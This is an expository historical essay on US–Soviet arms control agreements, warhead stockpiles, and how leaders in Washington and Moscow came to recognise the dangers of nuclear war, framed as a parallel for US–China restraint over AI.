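# Cold War Arms Control, the Shared Fear of Nuclear Escalation, and AI Restraint Between Adversaries

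## What the superpowers agreed between 1963 and 1991

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. Each side built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. From 1963 onward they also signed agreements that limited some of those weapons or lowered the chance of accidental war. They did so while spying on each other, arming opposite sides in regional wars and preparing for nuclear war against each other. The United States and China, which compete over artificial intelligence (AI), now face a similar problem of how to hold back together when they distrust each other.

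In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, traces the talks that followed to this crisis and to the unprecedented nuclear testing of the period.

### Arms control and disarmament

Such agreements are generally called arms control. The standard definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Vaynman quotes it in *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of when rival states sign such deals. By this definition, arms control is any military cooperation between "potential enemies" that is meant to make war less likely, to limit "its scope and violence if it occurs", or to lower the political and economic costs of being ready for one.

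This definition doesn't require fewer weapons. A telephone line between two capitals or a rule about how warships should pass each other counts as arms control if it makes war less likely. Disarmament, in the strict sense, means getting rid of weapons altogether. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, academic specialists began to prefer "arms control" in the early 1950s because "disarmament" was imprecise and carried utopian expectations. The United Nations still uses "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to the abolition of all arms. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the field's early years, left open whether arms control would reduce armaments at all.

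Some of the founders of arms control wanted to keep certain weapons. The arms control scholar Michael Krepon collected their competing definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Henry Kissinger, later the chief American go-between with Moscow, wrote that both sides should try to build "invulnerable retaliatory forces". Donald Brennan proposed that an agreement should remove more danger than its controls create. Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as an extension of military strategy. Making an enemy safer could make one's own side safer, because a frightened enemy might shoot first.

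### Deterrence, first strikes and missile defense

Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it, helps explain why a country would want its enemy's weapons to be safe. A nuclear threat deters only if the weapons behind it can survive a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. When each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, they live in mutual vulnerability, in which neither is safe but neither gains by attacking first.

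Both superpowers worked hard to keep their forces able to retaliate. They put intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly from one country to the other in about half an hour, in underground silos and hid other missiles in submarines. They also kept many weapons on alert. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that the Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its ICBMs on alert during the Cold War, able to launch within minutes. The United States kept about two-thirds of its operational long-range forces on alert. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert and kept only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea, so its deterrent depended heavily on the missiles in silos.

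Two inventions threatened this balance. One was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a set of radars and interceptors built to shoot down incoming missiles. Although it kills nobody, it can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one attacks and destroys 900 of the other's. The victim still has 100, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack makes no sense. If the attacker also has interceptors that can stop 100 missiles, they would achieve little against a full salvo of 1,000 but might stop all 100 that survive a first strike. The other country's planners therefore have reason to see the interceptors as preparation for an attack, and to build more missiles to overwhelm them.

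Interceptors that defend cities weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, while those that defend missile silos protect a country's own ability to do so. According to a State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States dropped an earlier plan for a "thin" defense of some American cities and began to install interceptors at two ICBM sites. The Soviet Union had a limited system around Moscow.

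The other invention was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys, and gains nothing by the exchange. If every missile carries ten, 100 missiles can threaten 1,000 silos, so MIRVs give an advantage to whoever shoots first. They are also a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defense, so one side's defenses give the other a reason to build MIRVs, and vice versa. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, saw the same pressure in Asia, writing that Indian MIRVs together with growing American missile defenses in the Pacific could lead China to put several warheads on its own missiles.

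### The agreements

The main US–Soviet agreements are of two kinds. Accident rules were meant to keep a mistake, false alarm or collision from growing into a war. Diplomats call many of them confidence-building measures because they reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Weapons limits restricted what the two sides could test, spread or deploy. Dates below are signing dates.

| Agreement | Signed | Kind | What it covered | How long it lasted |
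|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | June 1963 | Accident rule | A direct line for messages between Washington and Moscow | No end date; later agreements modernized it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | Weapons limit | A ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | No end date |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | Weapons limit | A ban on the spread of nuclear weapons to further states, with a promise of disarmament talks | 25 years from 1970; its members made it permanent in 1995 |
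| Accidents Measures Agreement | September 1971 | Accident rule | Safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and immediate notice of dangerous incidents | No end date |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | Accident rule | Conduct of warships and military aircraft that meet at sea | Three-year terms that renew automatically |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | Weapons limit | Tight caps on missile defenses | Until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
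| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Weapons limit | A freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers | Five years, to 1977; both sides then kept to it informally |
| Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | June 1973 | Accident rule | Urgent consultation whenever a nuclear war threatened | No end date |
| SALT II Treaty | June 1979 | Weapons limit | Caps on long-range missiles and bombers, including missiles with MIRVs | Never in force; the United States dropped its informal compliance in 1986 |
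| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | Accident rule | An office in each capital for exchanging notices | No end date |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Weapons limit | Elimination of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 until the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Launch notification agreement | May 1988 | Accident rule | Advance notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | No end date |
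| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement | June 1989 | Accident rule | Peacetime contact between the two armed forces, such as stray border crossings | No end date |
| START I Treaty | July 1991 | Weapons limit | Large cuts in long-range nuclear forces | 1994 to 2009 |

The last column shows that all seven accident rules outlived the Soviet Union. Two of the weapons limits also endured, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both of which many other countries joined. The five that capped the superpowers' own missiles and defenses have all ended. Accident rules burden governments little and take away no weapon their generals want, so their survival is weaker evidence of restraint than the survival of a missile treaty would be.

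Even the successful limits left much unrestricted. After the test ban, for example, the two superpowers continued testing by moving their explosions underground, as the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen records, and other nations gradually followed. China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980.

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where "strategic" means long-range. The first round took two and a half years, partly because the two forces were so different. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive, the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles and had added none since 1967. Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The Americans led in bombers and, because of MIRVs, in warheads. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement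 froze the number of launchers but allowed more warheads on each missile. Each country was to use its own satellites and other "national technical means" to check the other's compliance.

Three American presidents worked on SALT II, and its history shows how other disputes could disrupt arms control agreements. Jimmy Carter signed the treaty with Brezhnev in June 1979, and 19 senators sent a letter expressing serious concerns. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December led Carter to recall the treaty from the Senate. Both governments still said they would respect its main terms.

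New START, a 2010 successor to START I and the last in the line of treaties that began in 1972, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that no legally binding limits apply to the American and Russian arsenals for the first time in many decades. Russian officials said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

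### The arms race continued

The two sides kept competing despite the agreements. The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reprinted as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
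|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 |

The American column excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, while the Soviet totals for 1986 and 1991 appear to include them. The Soviet estimate rises by almost 6,000 between 1985 and 1986, which looks more like a change in counting than a year's production. TIME gives a lower 1986 peak of 40,159. Norris and Cochran put the number of retired Soviet warheads that year at about 4,300, which would explain most of the difference between the two figures. All the Soviet figures are uncertain because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces before the late 1980s.

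By either count, the Soviet arsenal roughly tripled in the fourteen years after SALT I. The United States had nearly eight warheads for every Soviet one in 1962, but by 1978 the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States. The American total peaked at 31,255 in 1967, five years before SALT I became the first agreement to limit American missiles, so SALT cannot explain why the total stopped growing.

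MIRVs account for much of the later growth in long-range weapons. Norris and Cochran estimate that Soviet ICBMs carried about 1,600 warheads in 1972 and more than 7,100 in 1986, although the number of ICBMs did not grow nearly as much. The negotiators had frozen the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and the competition moved to the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. American forces also grew larger and more ready. About 7,250 US long-range weapons were on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981.

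Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world had roughly 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. They write that the overwhelming part of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, although officials often credit arms control for it. Kristensen and Norris observe that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads and have not covered short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

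The agreements of 1963 to 1991 achieved little disarmament until the last few years of that period. Under Schelling and Halperin's definition, the test is whether they made war less likely, or preparing for it less costly, than it would otherwise have been, which is harder to measure.

### Why keep a bargain with an enemy?

States rarely make such bargains. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements of all types since 1713, not many more than the number of wars between states over the same period. Agreements are hard to reach because even when both sides would be better off with restraint, each is constantly tempted to gain an edge, often in secret, and a state that wrongly expects its rival to hold back may put its own security at risk.

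On 10 September 1987, President Ronald Reagan met his senior officials in a Miami hotel to discuss the unsettled points of the INF Treaty. The main one was how to check compliance, and the officials disagreed over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Moscow had reason for doubt too, because Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and wanted to build missile defenses. The two governments signed the treaty three months later. Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped, because leaders who are unsure of an enemy have more reason to try a closely monitored deal than leaders who are certain it will cheat.

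Fear of escalation is a more common explanation, but it can be at most part of the answer, because the danger was just as plain in the years when the arsenals were growing fastest. Escalation is the growth of a crisis or a small war into a larger one, up to a full nuclear exchange, whether or not anyone intends it. Leaders in both capitals knew that such a war would destroy their countries, and each knew that the other knew. On this view, seeing the same danger was enough, and neither side had to trust the other to keep its word when it could gain by secretly breaking it. It remains to explain what else made two hostile states keep these agreements, and whether any of it exists between the United States and China over AI.

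## How leaders in Washington and Moscow learned what a nuclear war would do

Fear of nuclear war could restrain the superpowers only if the few people who could order one had some idea of what it would do. Most of what they knew came from their own staffs, through secret casualty estimates, war-plan briefings and exercises. American archives have released many of the estimates and some records of the meetings about them. Soviet party transcripts survive from the 1950s, but for later decades historians depend heavily on what officers told interviewers as the Cold War ended.

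### The estimates for Eisenhower and Kennedy

In 1955 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, set up the secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee. Each year its staff worked through an imagined war with the Soviet Union and estimated the losses on both sides. Studies under President Harry Truman had dealt mainly with what American bombers would do to the Soviet Union. The figures below come from the declassified summaries in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

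| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days |
| 1959 | 1962, with US forces on alert for 48 hours beforehand | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | Autumn 1963, after a surprise attack | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month |

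Each figure depended on the scenario, but the estimates grew over time. In 1954 a forerunner of the subcommittee expected at most 9.6 million American deaths, because it thought the Soviet Union would have relatively few bombs. In the 1957 report, estimates of American deaths ranged from 46 million if air defenses were on high alert to 85 million if they were not.

The 1958 report described a war in which 553 Soviet weapons exploded on the United States and lethal radiation covered half the country at its greatest extent. The United States retaliated against every enemy city of more than 25,000 people. The staff still concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States." Eisenhower thought the retaliation caused about the right amount of destruction and opposed adding to it, since there was "a human limit" to what people could endure. Gerard Smith, a State Department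 official who later led the American delegation at SALT, objected on moral grounds and thought the retaliation excessive.

President John F. Kennedy heard his first report on what a nuclear war would do on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In an account published in 1990, Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled that Kennedy turned to him and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive thinks the remark may have followed this briefing.

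Kennedy's reaction to the 1963 report is better documented. A year earlier, the staff had still expected the United States to come out ahead, but they now found that neither country could escape very severe damage, even if the United States struck first. According to the record of a meeting on 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The hotline agreement and the test ban were already signed by then, so this finding cannot explain them, although the earlier briefings may have helped bring them about.

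At the same meeting General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Rusk doubted this, arguing that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to push the other too far.

### The single war plan

Eisenhower's remarks about a human limit led to a new war plan. In December 1958 he asked which kind of retaliation would best deter the Soviet Union, and General Thomas Hickey's staff compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two. They recommended the mixture, which they expected to cause casualties of more than 35 percent in the Soviet Union and 15 percent in China, and to leave the United States able to "prevail". They warned, however, that American survival might be doubtful once the Soviet Union had a long-range missile force.

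Their study became a basis for SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan for American nuclear forces, which Eisenhower approved in late 1960. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that the plan had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its sixteen options differed in how much warning time the forces would have. The first launched the bombers and missiles on alert at once, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. The planned strikes would have produced more radiation than the military chiefs' own limits permitted. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and some Army and Navy leaders thought the plan called for far more destruction than necessary.

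By the time Nixon took office, the plan had five main options, but all still meant massive attacks, according to the National Security Archive. On 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration, Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, went to the Pentagon for a briefing on the plan. In *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy'* (2005), the historian William Burr writes that its scale appalled them both. Nixon's chief of staff reported that the president "obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths", according to History News Network. Kissinger later called it "the height of immorality" to have no choice except killing 80 million people, a remark that Burr used for the title of *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (2005).

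Horror at the war plan led Nixon and Kissinger to look for smaller nuclear strikes that a president might actually order. Kissinger feared that without them the government would be paralyzed in a crisis, and that threats of an all-out attack were not credible. In January 1974 Nixon ordered new plans. Some officials doubted that anyone could use a few nuclear weapons without setting off a much larger war. Kissinger, according to a 1974 memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, worried that too weak a strike might persuade the enemy to keep fighting.

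### Malenkov's warning and retreat

Soviet leaders had to overcome communist doctrine, which held that capitalism made great wars inevitable and that the next one would finish capitalism off. On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the head of the Soviet government after Stalin's death, publicly broke with this view. He said that with modern weapons, a war with the United States would mean "the end of world civilization". Time's *Facing the Facts*, published that month, observed that this was news to the Russian public.

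At about the same time, four senior physicists from the Soviet bomb program, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote a secret warning in the form of an article. They argued that there was practically no defense against hydrogen bombs, that mass use of atomic weapons would devastate the warring countries, and that wind and rain would spread radioactive material around the world. They thought that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe. Later estimates are much less severe, even for much larger wars. The minister in charge of the program sent the article to Khrushchev, then the party's First Secretary, on 1 April and suggested publishing it under other scientists' names, but the leadership refused.

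The physicists' article was finished too late to be the source of Malenkov's speech. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), point out that it mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests and so cannot have been finished before late March. They think Malenkov may have heard the argument earlier in conversation. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, found that he had also received a report on the Soviet test of August 1953 and a translated article from the American magazine *Look* on the effects of a hydrogen bomb. Officials in Moscow stamped the translation top secret and sent it to 23 people, although the magazine was on public sale in the United States.

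Malenkov's rivals attacked the speech, and in April 1954 he took it back, saying that the Soviet Union would crush an atomic aggressor with the same weapons. They raised it again at a party Central Committee meeting in January 1955. Khrushchev complained there that foreign communists had mistaken Malenkov's words for the party line, according to the Wilson Center's record of the meeting, *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if a war would kill everybody.

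A week later, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), Khrushchev told party members that a new war would destroy capitalism but not civilization. This was essentially the old doctrine. The Central Committee had already resolved to remove Malenkov as premier, but his nuclear remark was only one of many charges in the party's decree, which also listed weak administration, failures in agriculture and closeness to Lavrentiy Beria, the executed secret police chief.

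### Khrushchev's change of mind

Khrushchev later recalled that after a full briefing on nuclear weapons in September 1953, "I couldn't sleep for several days", until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators* repeats the story. If the story is accurate, Khrushchev condemned Malenkov in 1955 for saying what he himself already believed. That is possible, since the two were competing for power, but Khrushchev may also have claimed to have changed his mind earlier than he did.

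According to documents from the time, the change came in the second half of 1955. Craig and Radchenko compared two Soviet diplomatic drafts. In July the leadership rejected wording that included the Soviet Union among the countries a nuclear war would devastate, but in December it left a similar passage unaltered. The Soviet Union had tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 22 November. The explosion destroyed almost everything within five kilometers and had visible effects 300 to 400 kilometers away, even though the designers had reduced the bomb's power. In January 1956 Kliment Voroshilov, the formal head of state, told Iranian visitors that "we'll all die", and Khrushchev, who was in the room, did not object. The next month Khrushchev told a party congress that the choice was between peaceful coexistence and the most destructive war in history.

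### The 1972 exercise

The fullest testimony on the Brezhnev years is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. The contractor BDM finished it in September 1995 for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength. The second volume contains interviews with 22 Soviet officers, weapons designers, analysts and officials, and with seven Americans. The interviews began around 1989, and John Hines, the senior author, returned to the best-informed people several times over three or four years. He worked from a list of questions and tried to see each person alone so that colleagues would not influence the answers. Many of the Soviet participants disliked tape recorders, so while some interviews survive as transcripts of tapes, others survive only as notes or summaries from memory.

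General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich had served on the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, from 1964 to 1990. In a taped interview in Moscow on 21 September 1992, he described three exercises from the early 1970s that began with an American first strike. Brezhnev, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and Defense Minister Andrei Grechko took part in the last one, in 1972. The General Staff's computer models assumed that the United States would fire 70 percent of its long-range arsenal, and the officers told the leaders what would follow:

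- The Soviet armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength.
- 80 million citizens would die.
- The country would lose 85 percent of its industrial capacity.
- Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose.

Danilevich said that Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified". The exercise included launches of real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press a button. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely only an exercise.

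Danilevich told this story twenty years after the event. He also said that the General Staff never published its summary because it considered the contents too damaging to morale, so there is no public Soviet document to compare with his account. Hines's notes from an earlier interview with him, in December 1990, also describe Brezhnev trembling when an exercise required a decision about nuclear weapons. The notes make it less likely that Danilevich invented the story later, but both accounts come from him. He did not say in which month the exercise took place, so his account does not show whether it came before or after Brezhnev signed SALT I that May.

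### Nuclear winter and Reagan's autumn of 1983

Most official estimates concentrated on blast and radiation and gave much less attention to fire, although the 1958 American report expected flames to burn out 169,000 square miles. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan described in *Science* what the smoke might do. Burning cities would send up black soot. Rain would wash some of it out, but soot that rose high enough would stay above the rain and block sunlight, cooling the ground below, an effect they called nuclear winter. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

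Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat and would reduce the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a milder and shorter cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. Modelling by Alan Robock and colleagues in 2007 made the danger look serious again. In their simulation, 150 million tonnes of smoke cooled the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C, and much of the cooling lasted for years because sunlight heated the soot and lifted it higher. Researchers now mainly disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would reach the upper atmosphere.

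Soviet military analysts had discussed effects on the climate years earlier, according to Burr and Savranskaya, though apparently without considering mass fires. The General Staff studied atmospheric effects in 1968 and 1972, but Hines and colleagues concluded that this work did not reach decision-makers until the early 1980s. Danilevich said the prospect of irreversible ecological change then altered strategy and policy. As an example, he said that when Fidel Castro urged Moscow to take a harder line, including possible nuclear strikes on the United States, Soviet officers explained what the fallout and other ecological effects would do to Cuba, and Castro's position softened. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, also said years later that the nuclear winter research had influenced him. Reagan mentioned it in a newspaper interview in 1985, but that year the Pentagon told Congress it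 gave no reason to change American strategy. The research came too late to affect the agreements of the 1960s and 1970s, so at most it helped to bring about those of Gorbachev's time.

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". On 18 November, a week after the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey briefed him on the American war plan, which he described in his diary as "a most sobering experience". In his 1990 memoir Reagan wrote that some people at the Pentagon had still thought a nuclear war was winnable, and that he had thought they were crazy.

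The following January, Reagan told Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won, and must never be fought." He had used almost the same words in a radio address in April 1982, before the film and the briefing, so while the diary is good evidence that they affected him, it is weaker evidence that they changed his mind.

### Why the militaries kept planning to fight

Throughout these years both militaries prepared to fight a nuclear war and to limit the damage from one. Craig and Radchenko argue that these preparations matter less than they seem to, because the leaders who could order a nuclear war were determined to avoid one, and that determination prevented it. Strategists who disagree point to the huge arsenals, the first-strike plans and the crises that leaders themselves started.

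A president can regard nuclear war as a catastrophe and still want officers to know what to do if it comes, so fearing war and planning for it conflict less than they seem to. Fear of war can even strengthen the case for striking first, because destroying some of an enemy's missiles when it is about to launch could save millions of lives. Burr and Savranskaya found that each side feared the other's strategy and thought it needed an option to strike first on warning of an attack. The American plan kept that option even after Kennedy's "stalemate" meeting, so a false warning could have started the war that both sides feared.

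The gap between leaders and officers was wider in Moscow. A 1968 Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. But according to Danilevich, the General Staff made its models less frightening after the 1972 exercise by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode and that fewer would burst at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. Planners then came to favor a first strike, and until the early 1980s they believed they could win. Other Soviet witnesses denied that a first strike was ever part of doctrine, and Kosygin reportedly forbade even discussing one.

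In the late 1970s the American historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet leaders did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought the better-prepared country could win. Burr and Savranskaya say the interviews do not support Pipes. That seems right about Brezhnev and Kosygin, but Danilevich's account of the General Staff in the 1970s is closer to Pipes's view than Burr and Savranskaya acknowledge.

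Brezhnev's fear did little to restrain the officers. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to the defense minister, who was free to decide what forces the country needed. Several of the Soviet witnesses also blamed the arms industry for building more missiles than the military wanted, although Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study, was not convinced.

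Leaders were not always more cautious than their militaries. Eisenhower approved SIOP-62, and Khrushchev pressed his demands over Berlin while putting the chance of a general war at about five percent. By 1981 the Soviet General Staff had itself concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Danilevich insisted that this conclusion applied to large-scale use, and that Soviet planners went on to study limited strikes, much as Nixon and Kissinger had. He also said that the military strongly opposed the concessions in SALT and START but accepted them because refusing "would not solve the main problem".

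## How each side learned that the other was afraid too

Secret briefings could make leaders dread nuclear war without showing them whether the enemy dreaded it too. A government that thinks only its own side is afraid expects no restraint from the other, so it has reason to build more weapons and even to prepare a first strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling gave the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

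Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two colleagues each receive a private note that tomorrow's meeting is cancelled. Each may still turn up, in case the other hasn't heard and is waiting. If someone announces the news while both are in the room, both can stay at home because each knows the other has heard.

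Governments never get to the end of that chain and probably don't need to. Mutual recognition requires only that each side sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this. Casualty estimates could show a government the danger, but not what the other side knew. For that, each side needed words or actions that the enemy could observe and had some reason to believe. Saying that it hated war was weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would say the same.

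### The letters of October 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other throughout the Cuban missile crisis. In his first letter, on 22 October, Kennedy told Khrushchev he had never assumed that a sane man would deliberately start a war that "no country could win". He was more worried that Moscow would misjudge American determination. In a long, emotional private letter on 26 October, Khrushchev wrote that he had been through two wars and that neither leader could stop another once it began. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten as the two men pulled harder on its ends, until nobody could untie it.

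The next day, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, he complained that Soviet forces could have mistaken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy expressed regret in his reply and wrote that both leaders had known the crisis was nearing a point where events "could have become unmanageable".

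Each man had therefore written to the other of his fear, but their concessions were better evidence of it than their letters. Khrushchev retreated in public, which somewhat damaged his standing. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had also spoken of generals eager for a fight.

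Because the promise about Turkey was secret, most Americans concluded that firmness alone had worked. Some Soviet officials drew a different lesson. Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet missile buildup that followed fits that remark at least as well as a shared wish for restraint.

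### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet reply

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy made the point in public, at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union, reminded them that it had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War, and said that both sides had "a mutually deep interest" in peace and in halting the arms race. He also announced new test ban talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

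Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government soon stopped jamming Voice of America, the US government's radio station. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by a president since Franklin Roosevelt. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests, which avoided a long quarrel over inspections, and the negotiators finished the treaty that month.

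Unlike the letters, the published speech let officials and citizens in both countries see what the leaders had admitted to each other. Khrushchev had other reasons to reply. He was quarreling bitterly with China, which opposed the test ban, and wanted better relations with Washington for reasons of his own.

### The scientists at Pugwash

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been talking since July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings that followed took the village's name. Participants came as private individuals, but the Soviet scientists needed official approval, and several of the Americans advised their government. Each side could therefore try out an idea on people close to the other's leaders without committing itself.

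Missile defense became one of their main subjects. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that defenses would speed up the arms race. The Soviet participants doubted that a purely defensive weapon could do harm. A smaller Soviet–American group continued the argument over the next few years. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet policy. Their influence is hard to trace because the scientists did not make the decisions and the records of those who did are sparse.

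### Missile defense from Glassboro to SALT

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met Prime Minister Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged Kosygin to give up a race in missile defenses. Kosygin answered angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", according to the historian Hal Brands in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*.

Both men thought a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Kosygin concluded that a government had a duty to shield its people from one, while McNamara thought that trying to do so would increase the danger, since an enemy that feared losing its power to retaliate would build more weapons.

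Soviet policy then moved toward McNamara's position. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote privately to the party leadership in favor of a joint halt to missile defenses. When SALT opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he was concerned that missile defenses were destabilizing. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Kissinger did not realize how much Soviet enthusiasm for them was fading.

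In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country's missile defenses to its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped Nixon persuade Congress to pay for a larger system. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and American officials worried that the news would leak to Congress. The talks led to the ABM Treaty of 1972, which left both countries almost undefended against missiles.

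Kissinger's advice to Nixon complicates the usual account, in which American strategists taught the Russians to accept vulnerability. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought a president who faced a heavier counterattack might show less resolve in a crisis. Congress, which doubted that the defenses would work and disliked their cost, did much to push the administration toward the treaty.

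### The Basic Principles of 1972

Three days after signing SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a list of twelve rules for dealings between their countries. They agreed that in the nuclear age there was no alternative to peaceful coexistence, promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, and renounced attempts to gain "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. Kissinger told members of Congress that SALT belonged to "a broad understanding about international conduct". Secretary of State William Rogers said the arms agreements reflected attitudes the two sides shared.

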